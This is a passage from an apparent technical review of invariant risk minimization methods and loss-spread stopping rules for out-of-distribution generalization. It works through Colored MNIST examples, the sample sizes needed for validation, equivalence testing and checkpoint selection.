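Bae and colleagues ran this symmetrical case, with the same error rates. They marked one label with a 3 × 3 patch in the top left corner and the other with a 2 × 2 patch in the bottom right. They then tested each model on data in which both cues were wrong 10%, 20% or 90% of the time.

The second column below is our prediction for a model that follows the cues when they agree and reads the digit when they don't. At 90%, both cues are right on 1% of images. They disagree on 18%, and the digit gives the right answer on 75% of those, so the predicted accuracy is 1% + 0.75 × 18% = 14.5%.

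| Error rate of both cues | Predicted accuracy | V-REx | IRMv1 | Meta-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| 20% | 88.0% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 56.8% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 54.5% |

V-REx and IRMv1 come within two points of the prediction in every row, so both almost certainly learned the balanced cues. V-REx had reached 68.6% in the same laboratory's test with colour as the only spurious feature, but adding a second made its penalty ineffective.

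Meta-IRM avoided the cues but hardly learned to recognize the digit. Its accuracy of 54.5% is far better than 13.5%, but it is still poor, since chance is 50% and a classifier that read every digit correctly would score 75%. Bae and colleagues describe the loss of performance as slight, which seems to understate it.

It's also unclear why meta-IRM avoided the cues. The balanced predictor satisfies the IRM constraint and has a much lower loss than the shape predictor, so solving IRM's problem more exactly would not make a model rely on the digit's shape. Meta-IRM's advantage must come from some other property of the training procedure. A stopping rule based on the spread can't explain the advantage alone, since both kinds of model can have a spread near zero.

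### How many environments are enough?

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, show that balanced cues are a general problem. In their model, each label produces two groups of normally distributed features. The invariant features have the same distribution for a given label in every environment, while the means and variances of the *environmental* features can change between environments. Let d_e be the number of environmental features and E the number of training environments.

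If the observed data are a linear function of these features and E > d_e, then under mild conditions every useful linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features. If instead E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses environmental features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one.

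A model can have equal loss in every training environment without being invariant. Suppose two environmental features have means (2, 1) for label 1 in one environment and (1, 2) in the other, with the signs reversed for the other label and a variance of 1 throughout. Their sum has the same mean, 3, and the same variance in both environments, so the best classifier on the sum is also the same in both and has the same loss. In a new environment where the means for label 1 are (−2, −2), that classifier would usually predict the wrong label. Adding a third training environment with means (2, 2) rules this out, because no weighted sum of the two features has the same mean in all three unless both weights are zero.

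This condition is somewhat weaker than the one Arjovsky and colleagues gave. With five invariant and five environmental features, it requires six environments instead of seven. But it is still a lower limit that real data rarely meet. An X-ray or photograph may contain dozens of incidental cues, while the chest X-ray studies described earlier had two to four sources of training data. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to V-REx and to penalties on the standard deviation of the risks.

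The problem is worse for nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. In high dimensions, almost all the training examples from an environment lie within a certain distance of its mean. By their formula, with 1,000 environmental features and a suitable choice of that distance, the predictor differs from a truly invariant model on only about 3 in 10¹⁴ training examples. Its losses, calibration and IRM penalty are practically the same as the invariant model's, and no realistic validation set would reveal the difference. If the new environment is far enough from the training ones and the correlations reverse, the predictor's accuracy can be close to zero.

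The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. The predictor's behaviour changes abruptly, and no such change was reported in the Colored MNIST experiments, where colour had clearly measurable effects within the training environments. The theorem still rules out a general guarantee of invariance based on validation losses alone.

Kamath and colleagues show when a few environments are enough. They assume that inputs take finitely many values and that each environment's probabilities depend on a set of parameters. Suppose this dependence is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it locally. Then, for almost every choice of two training environments, any representation that satisfies IRM's full constraint in both also satisfies it in the whole family. This explains why calibration failed only in the exactly symmetrical version of the colour-and-patch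 example. If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the relationship can change direction just outside the range they cover.

The finite inputs matter for this result because a finite set can be grouped in only finitely many ways, which makes a coincidence between two environments rare. Rosenfeld and colleagues' features vary continuously, so they have infinitely many weighted sums, and usually at least one balances. Real images are closer to this second case, since a network can combine their features in countless ways.

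### Testing the classifier instead of the loss

Since invariant predictors can have unequal losses, one could instead test IRM's condition that the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This test works when environments contain different mixes of easy and hard cases, but a model can pass the practical version without being invariant.

IRMv1 doesn't check every possible classifier. It only checks whether multiplying the model's output by a constant would lower the loss in some environment. Kamath and colleagues found that this weaker check can accept a model that uses colour. They replaced Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, one for the digit and one for the colour, and used half the squared error as the loss. The digit was wrong 10% of the time in every environment. Colour was wrong 20% and 25% of the time in training and 90% at test. We have added the spread, calculated from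 the predictors they report:

| Predictor | First training loss | Second training loss | Spread | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.008 | 0.38 |

The full constraint selects the digit alone. IRMv1 in its limiting form relies on colour even more than ERM does, and adding environments doesn't help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each. In this case the spread ranks the three predictors correctly, but the differences are so small that a user would need precise loss estimates to see them.

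The failure was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained the usual Colored MNIST network in the corresponding setting, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. But IRMv1 was clearly worse than ERM with a network that processed digit and colour separately, which is closer to the two-input calculation.

Several predictors can satisfy even the full IRM constraint, and equal loss may then help to choose between them. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors, each using a different input. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor because its training loss is lower, but its loss can rise to almost 0.50 in other environments. Choosing the predictor with the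 smaller spread of losses would select the first, whose worst loss is lower.

Neither test can therefore replace the other. The equal-loss test can reject an invariant model because one environment is noisier, while IRMv1's check can accept a model whose losses differ widely across environments. Applying both tests and investigating disagreements will catch more failures than using either alone, though a model that relies on balanced spurious features can still pass both.

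## How much validation data does the spread need, and where should the threshold lie?

The calculations so far have treated each environment's loss as exact, but it is an average over a finite validation set. Two such averages differ by chance even when the true risks are equal. With too little data, the stopping rule may not even distinguish a model that uses shape from one that uses colour. More data can't fix failures caused by problems such as balanced cues.

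### Sampling noise inflates the spread

Let v_e be the variance of a model's loss on single examples from environment e, and n_e the number of validation examples there. The average loss on those examples is approximately normally distributed around the true risk, with variance v_e/n_e (Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues, *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, 2017).

These errors don't cancel in the spread, because the formula squares each deviation. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, derive the size of the effect for m groups, with m − 1 as the divisor in the variance:

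expected variance of measured losses = variance of true risks + (1/m) Σ_e v_e/n_e

On average, the square of a measured loss exceeds the square of the true risk by v_e/n_e, so noise adds Σ v_e/n_e to the sum of squares over environments. Measuring deviations from the mean loss, which is also noisy, removes 1/m of this added noise. Dividing the remainder by m − 1 leaves the average of the v_e/n_e. The spread as defined earlier divides by m instead, so with two environments the noise term is half that average.

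The shape predictor on Colored MNIST has a loss of 0.288 when it is right and 1.386 when it is wrong, so v_e is 0.226. With 50 validation examples per environment, the noise term is half of 0.226/50, or 0.0023. A predictor whose true spread is zero will therefore typically have a measured spread of about 0.048, the square root of the noise term. With 5,000 examples per environment, the typical measured spread falls to 0.0048.

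An identity from a proof by Xie and colleagues shows why estimating the spread takes so much data. With environments of equal size, the variance of the measured losses across environments equals the total variance over all examples minus the average variance within environments. For the colour-only predictor, we calculate a total variance of 0.384 and an average variance within environments of 0.376. The rule therefore has to detect a difference between environments that accounts for only 2% of the variation in the predictor's loss.

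### Two environments and a threshold of 0.02

With two environments, a spread below 0.02 means a loss gap below 0.04. The chance of passing one check with 50 examples per environment follows in four steps:

1. The shape predictor's two possible losses are 1.099 apart and it is wrong 25% of the time, so the standard deviation per example is 1.099 × √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.476 in both environments. The colour-only predictor's losses are 1.735 apart, which gives 0.694 in the first environment and 0.520 in the second.
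2. The standard error of the gap is √(0.476²/50 + 0.476²/50) = 0.095 for shape and √(0.694²/50 + 0.520²/50) = 0.123 for colour.
3. The true gap for shape is zero, so the limits of ±0.04 lie 0.42 standard errors on either side of it. A normal variable falls in that range 33% of the time.
4. The true gap for colour is 0.173, so the same limits lie between 1.74 and 1.09 standard errors below it. A normal variable falls there 10% of the time.

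| Validation examples per environment | Shape alone passes | Colour alone passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33% | 10% |
| 200 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 82% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 94% | under 0.001% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | practically never |

The normal approximation is rough in the first row because each loss takes only two values. An exact count gives about 27% for shape and 13% for colour. By either calculation, the rule rejects the right model most of the time and accepts the wrong one in roughly a tenth of checks, so it is of little use.

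Bae and colleagues don't state how many images they held out. Their training environments had 25,000 images each, and a 20% split would give 5,000, so noise was probably a minor problem in their main experiment. Hospital datasets are often much smaller, and a larger validation set leaves fewer examples for training. In one experiment, Mahsereci and colleagues had only 200 examples of breast-cancer data for training and validation. With 60 held out, the validation loss fell throughout the run, so it never indicated a stopping point. With 10,000 held-out MNIST images, the stopping points were close to the lowest test loss.

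One could subtract an estimate of the noise term from the measured variance and set any negative result to zero. Lum and colleagues adopt this correction, which William Cochran introduced in 1954. According to *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*, it is unbiased before the truncation at zero, provided the estimates of the sampling variances are unbiased. It suits reporting better than stopping, because it removes the average error but not the scatter. We calculate that, with 50 examples per environment and a threshold of 0.02, the correction raises the shape predictor's chance of passing from 33% to 72%, but also raises the colour predictor's from 10% to 35%.

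### Repeated checks and false stops

A training run checks the spread many times and stops at the first pass. If a colour-based model had an independent 10% chance of passing each check, it would have about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Statisticians call this problem *peeking*. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates it with 200 flips of a fair coin, testing for bias at the 5% level after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 flips. In 16.5% of runs, at least one of the five tests wrongly found a bias. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that with no limit on the number of flips, most standard tests are practically certain to produce a false finding.

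Those examples add new data at every check, whereas a training run usually checks a changing model on the same validation set, so the errors carry over from one check to the next. For a model that uses only colour, the measured spread is half the difference between the two observed disagreement rates, multiplied by the extra loss from a misleading colour. If colour happens to disagree with the label equally often in both validation samples, the spread is zero at every checkpoint, however confident the model is. With 50 examples per environment, this happens in about 4% of validation sets.

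Ten checks on one validation set therefore count as fewer than ten independent checks, and the chance of a false stop is between 10% and 64%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes a similar point about the ImageNet test set. Image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers can compare many more of them on one test set than the standard bound for independent errors implies. Successive checkpoints of one network are probably even more alike than those classifiers.

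The same correlation weakens the safeguard of requiring several passes in a row. If the checks were independent, requiring three passes would cut the colour predictor's chance of passing from 10% to 0.1%. But if the model barely changes between checks, requiring three passes is hardly better than requiring one.

A separate validation set, used only to confirm a stop, gives better protection. A colour-based model that passed by luck would have only a 10% chance of passing again on 50 new examples per environment. Each failed confirmation makes the new set less reliable for later checks, because the decision to continue training depended on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives an algorithm, Thresholdout, for rationing such checks. It compares the difference between training and held-out averages with a noisy threshold, and deducts one from a fixed budget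 whenever the difference is too large. Rationing matters more when someone tunes many runs on one validation set than in a single run, where each check only determines whether training continues.

### Failing to find a difference does not establish equality

If we stop when the gap between the environments is no longer statistically significant, we can mistake a lack of data for evidence of invariance. With 50 examples per environment, the colour-only predictor's true gap is only 1.41 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level would miss it about 71% of the time.

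Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the same mistake in biology. In their example, two small groups' heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data cannot rule out a difference of more than three beats per minute. They recommend *equivalence testing*, which starts by assuming that a meaningful difference exists. The researcher chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests two hypotheses: that the true difference exceeds this limit in the positive direction, and that it does so in the negative direction. The data support equivalence only if they reject both.

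Passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely within the chosen limits. A small, precisely measured difference can be statistically significant and still pass. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* stresses that the usual significance test and the equivalence test may both reject their null hypotheses, or neither may, so the result of one does not determine the result of the other.

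For the stopping rule, the limits are ±0.04 and the interval is the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. With 50 examples per environment, the shape predictor's interval extends 0.157 on each side, so it cannot fit within the limits. We calculate that the shape predictor needs about 770 examples per environment before it can pass, even if its measured losses are identical across environments, and about 2,400 to pass 80% of the time. That is a lot of data, but the test passes a model with a true gap of exactly 0.04 only 5% of the time, whereas the plain threshold would pass it about half the time even with unlimited data.

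A *bootstrap* interval avoids the normal approximation. It comes from repeatedly resampling each environment's validation examples with replacement and recalculating the gap each time. The middle 90% of these gaps form the interval.

Bootstrapping the spread across more than two environments adds resampling noise to the sampling noise already in the estimate. Lum and colleagues tested this on simulated accuracies for 100 groups of about 50 people each. When all groups had the same true accuracy, the nominal 95% intervals for the variance never contained the true value of zero, even after they subtracted the sampling noise. Subtracting the resampling noise as well raised coverage to over 99%. When true accuracy varied between groups, subtracting both gave 93–95% coverage, compared with 10–15% for the uncorrected intervals.

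Bootstrapping the signed gap between each pair of environments is simpler, since noise is as likely to lower a signed gap as to raise it. If every pair's true gap is below 0.04 in absolute value, the true spread is below 0.02, because a standard deviation with divisor m is at most half the range.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify such limits objectively, and should report an upper bound on the difference instead of a pass or a fail. If harm grows with the difference, readers can convert this into a bound on the harm. On Colored MNIST, the test loss exceeds the mean validation loss by 7.5 times the gap between the environments' validation losses. With 50 examples per environment, a shape predictor with a measured gap of zero has a 95% upper bound of 0.157 on its gap. This allows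 an excess of 1.17, not far below the colour-only predictor's actual excess of 1.30. With 5,000 examples per environment, the bound on the excess falls to 0.12.

A stopping rule requires a limit because it has to give a yes or no. But reporting the bound with the final model would show readers how much the validation data could have missed. Koobs and Koning warn that an ordinary bound is invalid if the confidence level is picked after seeing the results, and they construct a version that remains valid in that case.

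### Ways to set the threshold

The table gives the chance that each predictor meets each of five possible stopping conditions. For conditions that require three passes, it gives a range, from the chance if the checks are independent to the chance if they are perfectly correlated.

| Condition | Shape, 50 examples | Colour, 50 examples | Shape, 5,000 examples | Colour, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
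| Spread below 0.02 | 33% | 10% | over 99.9% | about 0 |
| Gap within 1.96 standard errors | 95% | 71% | 95% | about 0 |
| Spread below 5% of mean loss | 45% | 10% | over 99.9% | about 0 |
| Spread below 0.02 three times in a row | 3–33% | 0.1–10% | over 99.9% | about 0 |
| 90% interval for the gap within ±0.04 | about 0 | about 0 | 99% | about 0 |

With 5,000 examples, all five conditions separate the two predictors. With 50, the first four accept the colour predictor, and the last rejects it only because it rejects every predictor.

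The excess test loss that a fixed threshold allows depends on the new environment. On Colored MNIST, a true spread of 0.02 implies a test loss 0.30 above the mean validation loss. Limiting that excess to 0.10 would require a threshold of about 0.0067. An equivalence test with limits three times as narrow needs nine times as much data, or roughly 22,000 examples per environment.

If the threshold is a multiple of the standard error, having less data makes the condition easier to meet, when it should be harder. Scaling a threshold to noise makes sense for other purposes. For example, Mahsereci and colleagues stop training when the gradient of the loss is small compared with its sampling noise, because such a gradient gives little guidance on how to improve the model. But a loss gap that is smaller than its noise may still be real.

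Setting the threshold as a fraction of the mean loss makes it independent of the loss's scale, which helps when comparing tasks. However, if a network overfits and its mean validation loss doubles, the allowed spread also doubles.

The interval condition seems the soundest of these, as long as its limits reflect how much harm is tolerable, not what the available data can satisfy. It still needs a ceiling on the mean loss or a warm-up period, because an untrained network also has equal losses across environments.

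### Small and unequal environments

The smallest environment largely determines the noise in the spread. If one environment has 5,000 validation examples and the other has 50, the shape predictor passes the 0.02 threshold 45% of the time, compared with 33% when both have 50. The extra 4,950 examples help little because the loss in the smaller environment is as uncertain as before. The count should also include only independent examples, since 50 X-rays from ten patients may carry little more information than one X-ray from each.

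Adding environments can make a fixed threshold harder to meet. With 30 environments of 50 examples each, the shape predictor's measured spread is usually close to 0.066 and would almost never fall below a threshold of 0.02. Each environment would need about 550 examples for the expected squared spread to fall to the square of that threshold. Unequal environment sizes also increase the noise. In one of Lum and colleagues' simulations, the 100 groups ranged from 10 to 90 people, which by the formula produces about 39% more noise than equal groups of 50.

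Dropping the small environments would reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that in fairness audits this excludes people who are already marginalised. Weighting each environment by its size has a milder version of the same problem, because a large failure at a small hospital would barely change the result. Pairwise intervals keep every environment in the comparison and show which ones have too little data to support a conclusion.

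### Why training losses cannot replace validation losses

The training spread can't replace the validation spread, even though training sets are much larger and would reduce sampling noise. Memorisation makes training losses nearly equal across environments, as we saw with V-REx's penalty. A network that gives every training label a probability of at least 99.9% has a training spread of at most about 0.0005, which passes any reasonable threshold.

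Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting the training data perfectly can also prevent a model from becoming invariant. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is normally distributed around y(μ_c + θμ_s). The vector μ_c is the stable signal, and μ_s is the spurious signal, which is orthogonal to μ_c. The number θ varies between environments, within the range −1 to 1. It is 1 in the first training environment and not too far below zero in the second. A linear classifier's *robust error* is its highest error rate over all values of θ.

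The theorem concerns classifiers that fit the training data with a *margin*, meaning that every training example lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least a certain distance from it. For more than 65 examples per environment, any target error and any sufficiently small margin, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

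- A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with robust error below the target.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, fits all the training data with a margin.
- Every classifier learned from the data that fits them with the chosen margin has a robust error of at least 50%.

The third statement holds even though the classifier that points along μ_c is invariant and fits the training data. The data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit.

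The proof starts from the error rate of a classifier w, which depends on w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s. If w relies on the spurious signal at least as much as on the stable one, this sum is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the error there is at least 50%. In very high dimensions, only the part of w that is a weighted sum of training examples noticeably affects predictions. Fitting every example with a margin requires substantial weight on the examples from the first environment, all of which contain the full spurious signal. If the stable signal is weak enough in comparison, w relies more on the spurious one.

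The two-stage algorithm avoids this by using held-out data. It computes one classifier per environment from half of the examples, then uses the other half to choose how to combine them. The combination must give positive examples the same average score in both environments, which makes the spurious parts cancel, up to sampling error. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the held-out examples.

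Wald and colleagues ran simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. V-REx and IRMv1 had lower robust error than ERM with few dimensions. Beyond roughly 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank as dimensions increased. The two-stage method, with a V-REx penalty in its second stage, remained robust.

The theorem shows that such settings exist for linear classifiers, not that every network that memorises its data relies on spurious features. It still gives a reason to stop before the network fits every training example, since it doesn't apply to earlier checkpoints. Wald and colleagues' algorithm goes further than a stopping rule by using the held-out data to change the classifier itself.

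## Which checkpoint does each rule keep from the same training run?

We can compare the rules by applying them all to the invented Colored MNIST training run below. The network first learns colour, then a penalty on unequal losses pushes it towards using shape.

| Checkpoint | What the network uses | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Mean | Spread | Test loss |
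|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (untrained) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| B | Colour, at 70% confidence | 0.526 | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.042 | 1.119 |
| C | Colour, at 85% confidence | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.087 | 1.724 |
| D | Shape, at 65% confidence | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.586 |
| E | Shape, at 75% confidence | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.562 |

These are exact expected losses, so they leave out sampling noise. A real network would also change more gradually and mix the two features.

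| Rule | Checkpoint kept | Accuracy in training environments | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean loss | C | 85% | 10% |
| Lowest loss in the worst environment | C | 85% | 10% |
| Lowest mean loss plus 1.5 times the spread | B | 85% | 10% |
| First spread below 0.02 | A | 50% | 50% |
| First spread below 0.02, skipping the start | D | 75% | 75% |
| Lowest mean loss among checkpoints with spread below 0.02 | E | 75% | 75% |

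Patience-based stopping on the mean loss keeps checkpoint C, however long the patience, because the mean never falls back to 0.423. Choosing by the worst environment's loss doesn't help, because colour's loss in its worse environment is 0.509, still below shape's 0.562.

Adding the spread to the mean loss works only if the spread has enough weight. We calculate that a weight below 1.38 keeps C, a weight between 1.38 and 1.85 keeps B, and a higher weight keeps E. B follows colour on every image, as C does, but less confidently. The weight of 1.39 that Xie and colleagues recommend for training with two environments is just high enough to keep B instead of C.

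The plain spread rule stops at A because an untrained network is equally bad in every environment. Bae and colleagues write that training stops when the spread "decreases below" the threshold. Read literally, this requires the spread to be above the threshold first and then fall below it, so the rule would pass over A and stop at D without a separate safeguard. But if a network learned shape from the beginning, its spread would never exceed the threshold, so this version of the rule would never stop training.

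### What each rule costs

Keeping E instead of C lowers accuracy by ten percentage points in environments like the training ones. Suppose each new environment either resembles the training data or has colour reversed. E then has the higher average accuracy if more than about 13% of the new environments are reversed, and the lower average loss if more than about 11% are. A hospital group adding a site much like its existing ones could reasonably prefer C.

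The spread rule risks underfitting because it accepts the first checkpoint that passes. Here the underfitting is slight, since D has a loss 0.023 higher than E but gives the same answers. A real network stopped that early might also misread many digits, and the spread would not show it. Even a network that used shape with only 51% confidence would have a spread of zero.

Either rule can result in the longer training run. With a patience of one check, the mean-loss rule would stop at D and return C, before the network reached E. The spread rule would also stop at D if it ignored the start of training. Finding E requires more training, and confirming that no later checkpoint is better requires training beyond E.

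Choosing a checkpoint by pooled mean loss needs no environment labels. Every other rule in the table needs them for the validation data, and a penalty such as V-REx's needs them for the training data. The labels are useful only if the environments differ enough. Qiao and Low suggest that adding data from more environments may encourage even ERM to learn stable features, because many separate spurious correlations may be harder to learn together than one stable relation. If this hypothesis is right, collecting data from more environments would help even a user who ignores the labels.

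If an ERM run contains only checkpoints A, B and C, a spread rule that skips the start never reaches its threshold, so training runs to the maximum length. This wastes computing time, but the user can see that no trained checkpoint had nearly equal losses across environments. The mean-loss rule would return C with no sign of a problem.

### Ranking checkpoints is different from ending the run

The spread is more useful for ranking checkpoints after a full run than for deciding when to stop training. After the full run, checkpoints A, D and E all have zero spread, and the rule keeps E because it has the lowest mean loss of the three. If the spread also decides when to stop, training does not continue past A.

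In the study mentioned earlier, Apicella and colleagues found a similar reversal with ordinary criteria. For the tabular datasets, each with at least 1,000 examples, they trained small networks with one hidden layer and 0.3 to 50 parameters per training example for up to 20,000 epochs. For the image datasets, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

Apicella and colleagues trained every run to the end, then worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. Both procedures therefore selected a checkpoint from the same run, but early stopping had fewer to select from. For each selected checkpoint, they calculated the gap between its test score and the best test score at any epoch, as a percentage of the best. The table gives the 95th percentile of this gap for tabular networks trained with cross-entropy.

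| Final measure | Criterion on validation data | Gap after a full run | Gap with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| Macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% |
| Matthews correlation | Cross-entropy | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Matthews correlation | Matthews correlation | 10.7% | 32.4% |

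Macro-F1 weights rare and common classes equally, and the Matthews correlation measures agreement between predicted and true classes. Apicella and colleagues tested four criteria for each final measure, including two other losses. In all three cases, choosing the checkpoint by the final measure itself gave the smallest gap of the four after a full run, but the largest when that measure also determined when training stopped.

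The image results were less consistent. With cross-entropy training, using accuracy to stop training as well as to choose the checkpoint raised the gap only from 1.8% to 3.0%. With a loss designed to tolerate mislabelled examples, the gap for macro-F1 rose from 3.7% to 97.2%, so in the worst cases early stopping kept a nearly useless model.

A patience of 20 epochs is very short for a run of up to 20,000, and a longer patience would probably narrow the differences. The study had no separate environments and did not test the spread. Apicella and colleagues suggest that future work use one function to rank checkpoints and another to end training.

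### Penalty warm-up and when to begin checking

Training with IRM or V-REx usually starts with a *warm-up*, a period with no penalty or a very weak one. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes the warm-up for V-REx as a number of steps during which the penalty's weight is zero, so that the network can learn a preliminary model from the ordinary loss.

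The spread rule needs a safeguard, and training needs a warm-up, because a constant prediction has equal losses across environments when label frequencies are the same in each. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a penalty that starts before the network has learned any predictive features pushes it towards a constant prediction. In the illustrative run, an early penalty would hold the network near A.

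*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* reports that nine methods, including IRMv1 and V-REx, all failed on Colored MNIST when their penalties applied from a random start. They failed at each of five penalty strengths, even though the researchers chose the stopping epoch by test accuracy. V-REx reached 53.1% from a random start and 69.3% after a warm-up with ERM, but too long a warm-up could lower test performance by more than 20%.

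A period of learning colour helps a network to use shape later because, as Qiu and colleagues found, a network can learn both features at the same time. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves this for a simple model with two training environments, in which the spurious feature stays ahead if it is stronger. Krueger and colleagues observed something similar. After a few epochs of ERM, their network scored about 85% in training and 15% on the test environment, as a colour-based model would, but its accuracy on greyscale images kept improving. The network has therefore already learned something about shape when the penalty starts.

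Researchers have used very different warm-up lengths:

- *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) follows the original IRM work in imposing a large penalty after step 190, here in a run of 1,000 steps.
- *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes a search over six lengths from 0 to 250 epochs. Clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients at the end of the warm-up also improved IRMv1.
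- *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports a range of 1 to 10,000 steps for wildlife photographs. On another dataset, the penalty instead rose steadily over the first 200 epochs.
- Rockenschaub and colleagues used 100 steps by default and searched between 1 and 1,000.

These numbers do not transfer easily between tasks. A step may process one small batch or the entire training set, so 190 steps can mean very different amounts of training. Pretrained networks need far fewer training steps, as Qiao and Low point out, so they probably need a shorter warm-up.

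Krueger and colleagues propose increasing the penalty when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to widen, which can be detected using only the training environments. On Colored MNIST, average training accuracy above 85% is a clear sign of memorisation. They developed this timing rule from their Colored MNIST runs and had not tested it on another task.

The simplest stopping rule is to start checking the spread only once the penalty reaches its full weight. Any record of the best mean loss should be reset then. Otherwise, patience-based stopping will compare every later checkpoint with C, detect no improvement, and return a model from before the penalty had any effect.

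Rockenschaub and colleagues trained V-REx with ordinary early stopping, using a patience of ten epochs. With their default warm-up of 100 batches, the penalty was active before the first epoch ended. With a warm-up of several epochs, early stopping could keep a checkpoint from before the penalty was active. They trained on three of four intensive-care data sources at a time and tested on the fourth. V-REx raised the AUC for predicting kidney injury from 0.683 to 0.754 on Swiss data, but lowered it on each of the other three sources, by up to 0.148. We can't tell from the study how much of this was due to the penalty's timing or to the stopping rule.

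Meta-IRM has no such starting point for the checks. The algorithm Bae and colleagues published starts from random parameters, includes the σ term in every update and lists no warm-up. But they give σ a very small weight, so it may interfere less with early learning than V-REx's penalty does.

A low penalty is also not a safe reason to stop training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) reports that overfitting can shrink the penalties of both IRM and V-REx.

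### A combined rule

Adding a warm-up, a ceiling on the mean loss, a limit on the spread and a fallback turns the rule that keeps checkpoint E into a complete procedure. We put this procedure together from the pieces above. Researchers have tested related criteria, but we know of no direct test of this combination.

```
set the warm-up W, the ceiling K, the spread limit τ,
    the patience P and the maximum number of checks T
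best = none
count = 0
for t = 1 to T:
    train until the next check
    if t ≤ W: go to the next check
    for each training environment e:
        L[e] = average loss on the held-out examples from e
    M = mean of the values L[e]
    s = standard deviation of the values L[e]
    if M < K and s < τ and (best is none or M < mean loss of best):
        best = current model
        count = 0
    else if best is not none:
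        count = count + 1
        if count = P: stop training
if best is not none: return best
else: report that no checkpoint qualified, and use the fallback
```

Suppose the warm-up covers one check, the ceiling is 0.60, the spread limit is 0.02 and the patience is two checks. The rule skips A and rejects B and C because their spreads exceed the limit. It saves D, then replaces it with E. If the next two checks bring no improvement, it stops and returns E. The rule starts counting checks without improvement only after a checkpoint has qualified, so the rise in mean loss from C to D does not end the run.

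Saving the best checkpoint matters because further training can move a network away from a good solution. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, networks started from a solution that already used shape and were trained with the strongest penalty in the search range. Their test accuracy still fell during training because they drifted back towards using colour. In such a run, the last checkpoint would be worse than the saved one.

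The ceiling is the hardest setting to choose on real data because it depends on how well the stable features predict the label.

The rule can also choose a network that relies on colour, which the five checkpoints don't show. A network that uses colour with 59% confidence has a mean loss of 0.582 and a spread of 0.018, so it passes both limits and the rule prefers it to D, although it classifies only 10% of test images correctly. The warm-up should exclude such a network when it appears between A and B, but a penalty may produce one again later by making the network less confident in colour before it relies on shape. If that happened and training ended at D, the rule would return the colour-based network.

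Continuing training to checkpoint E solves this problem, because E has a lower mean loss. A stricter spread limit also works. With a ceiling of 0.60, we calculate that a spread limit of 0.014 rejects every model that uses only colour. The two limits therefore need to be set together, and a stricter one requires more validation data.

The fallback matters most in a run that never gets beyond C. Returning the checkpoint with the lowest mean loss would give C, as would ignoring the spread. Returning the lowest spread below the ceiling would give B, which has a lower test loss than C but the same 10% accuracy. It is better to report the failure, then change the penalty or look for more varied environments. If someone needs a model immediately, C is sensible only for environments that closely resemble the training ones.

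## Do selection rules that measure stability choose better models?

We know of no published experiment that applies the spread rule and mean-loss stopping to the same training runs. The closest evidence comes from rules that choose among finished models or saved checkpoints using both validation accuracy and a measure of stability across the training environments. Compared with selecting on validation accuracy alone, the average effect of these rules on photograph benchmarks has ranged from a gain of 1.7 percentage points to a loss of about one. On Colored MNIST, most of the models they chose still relied on colour.

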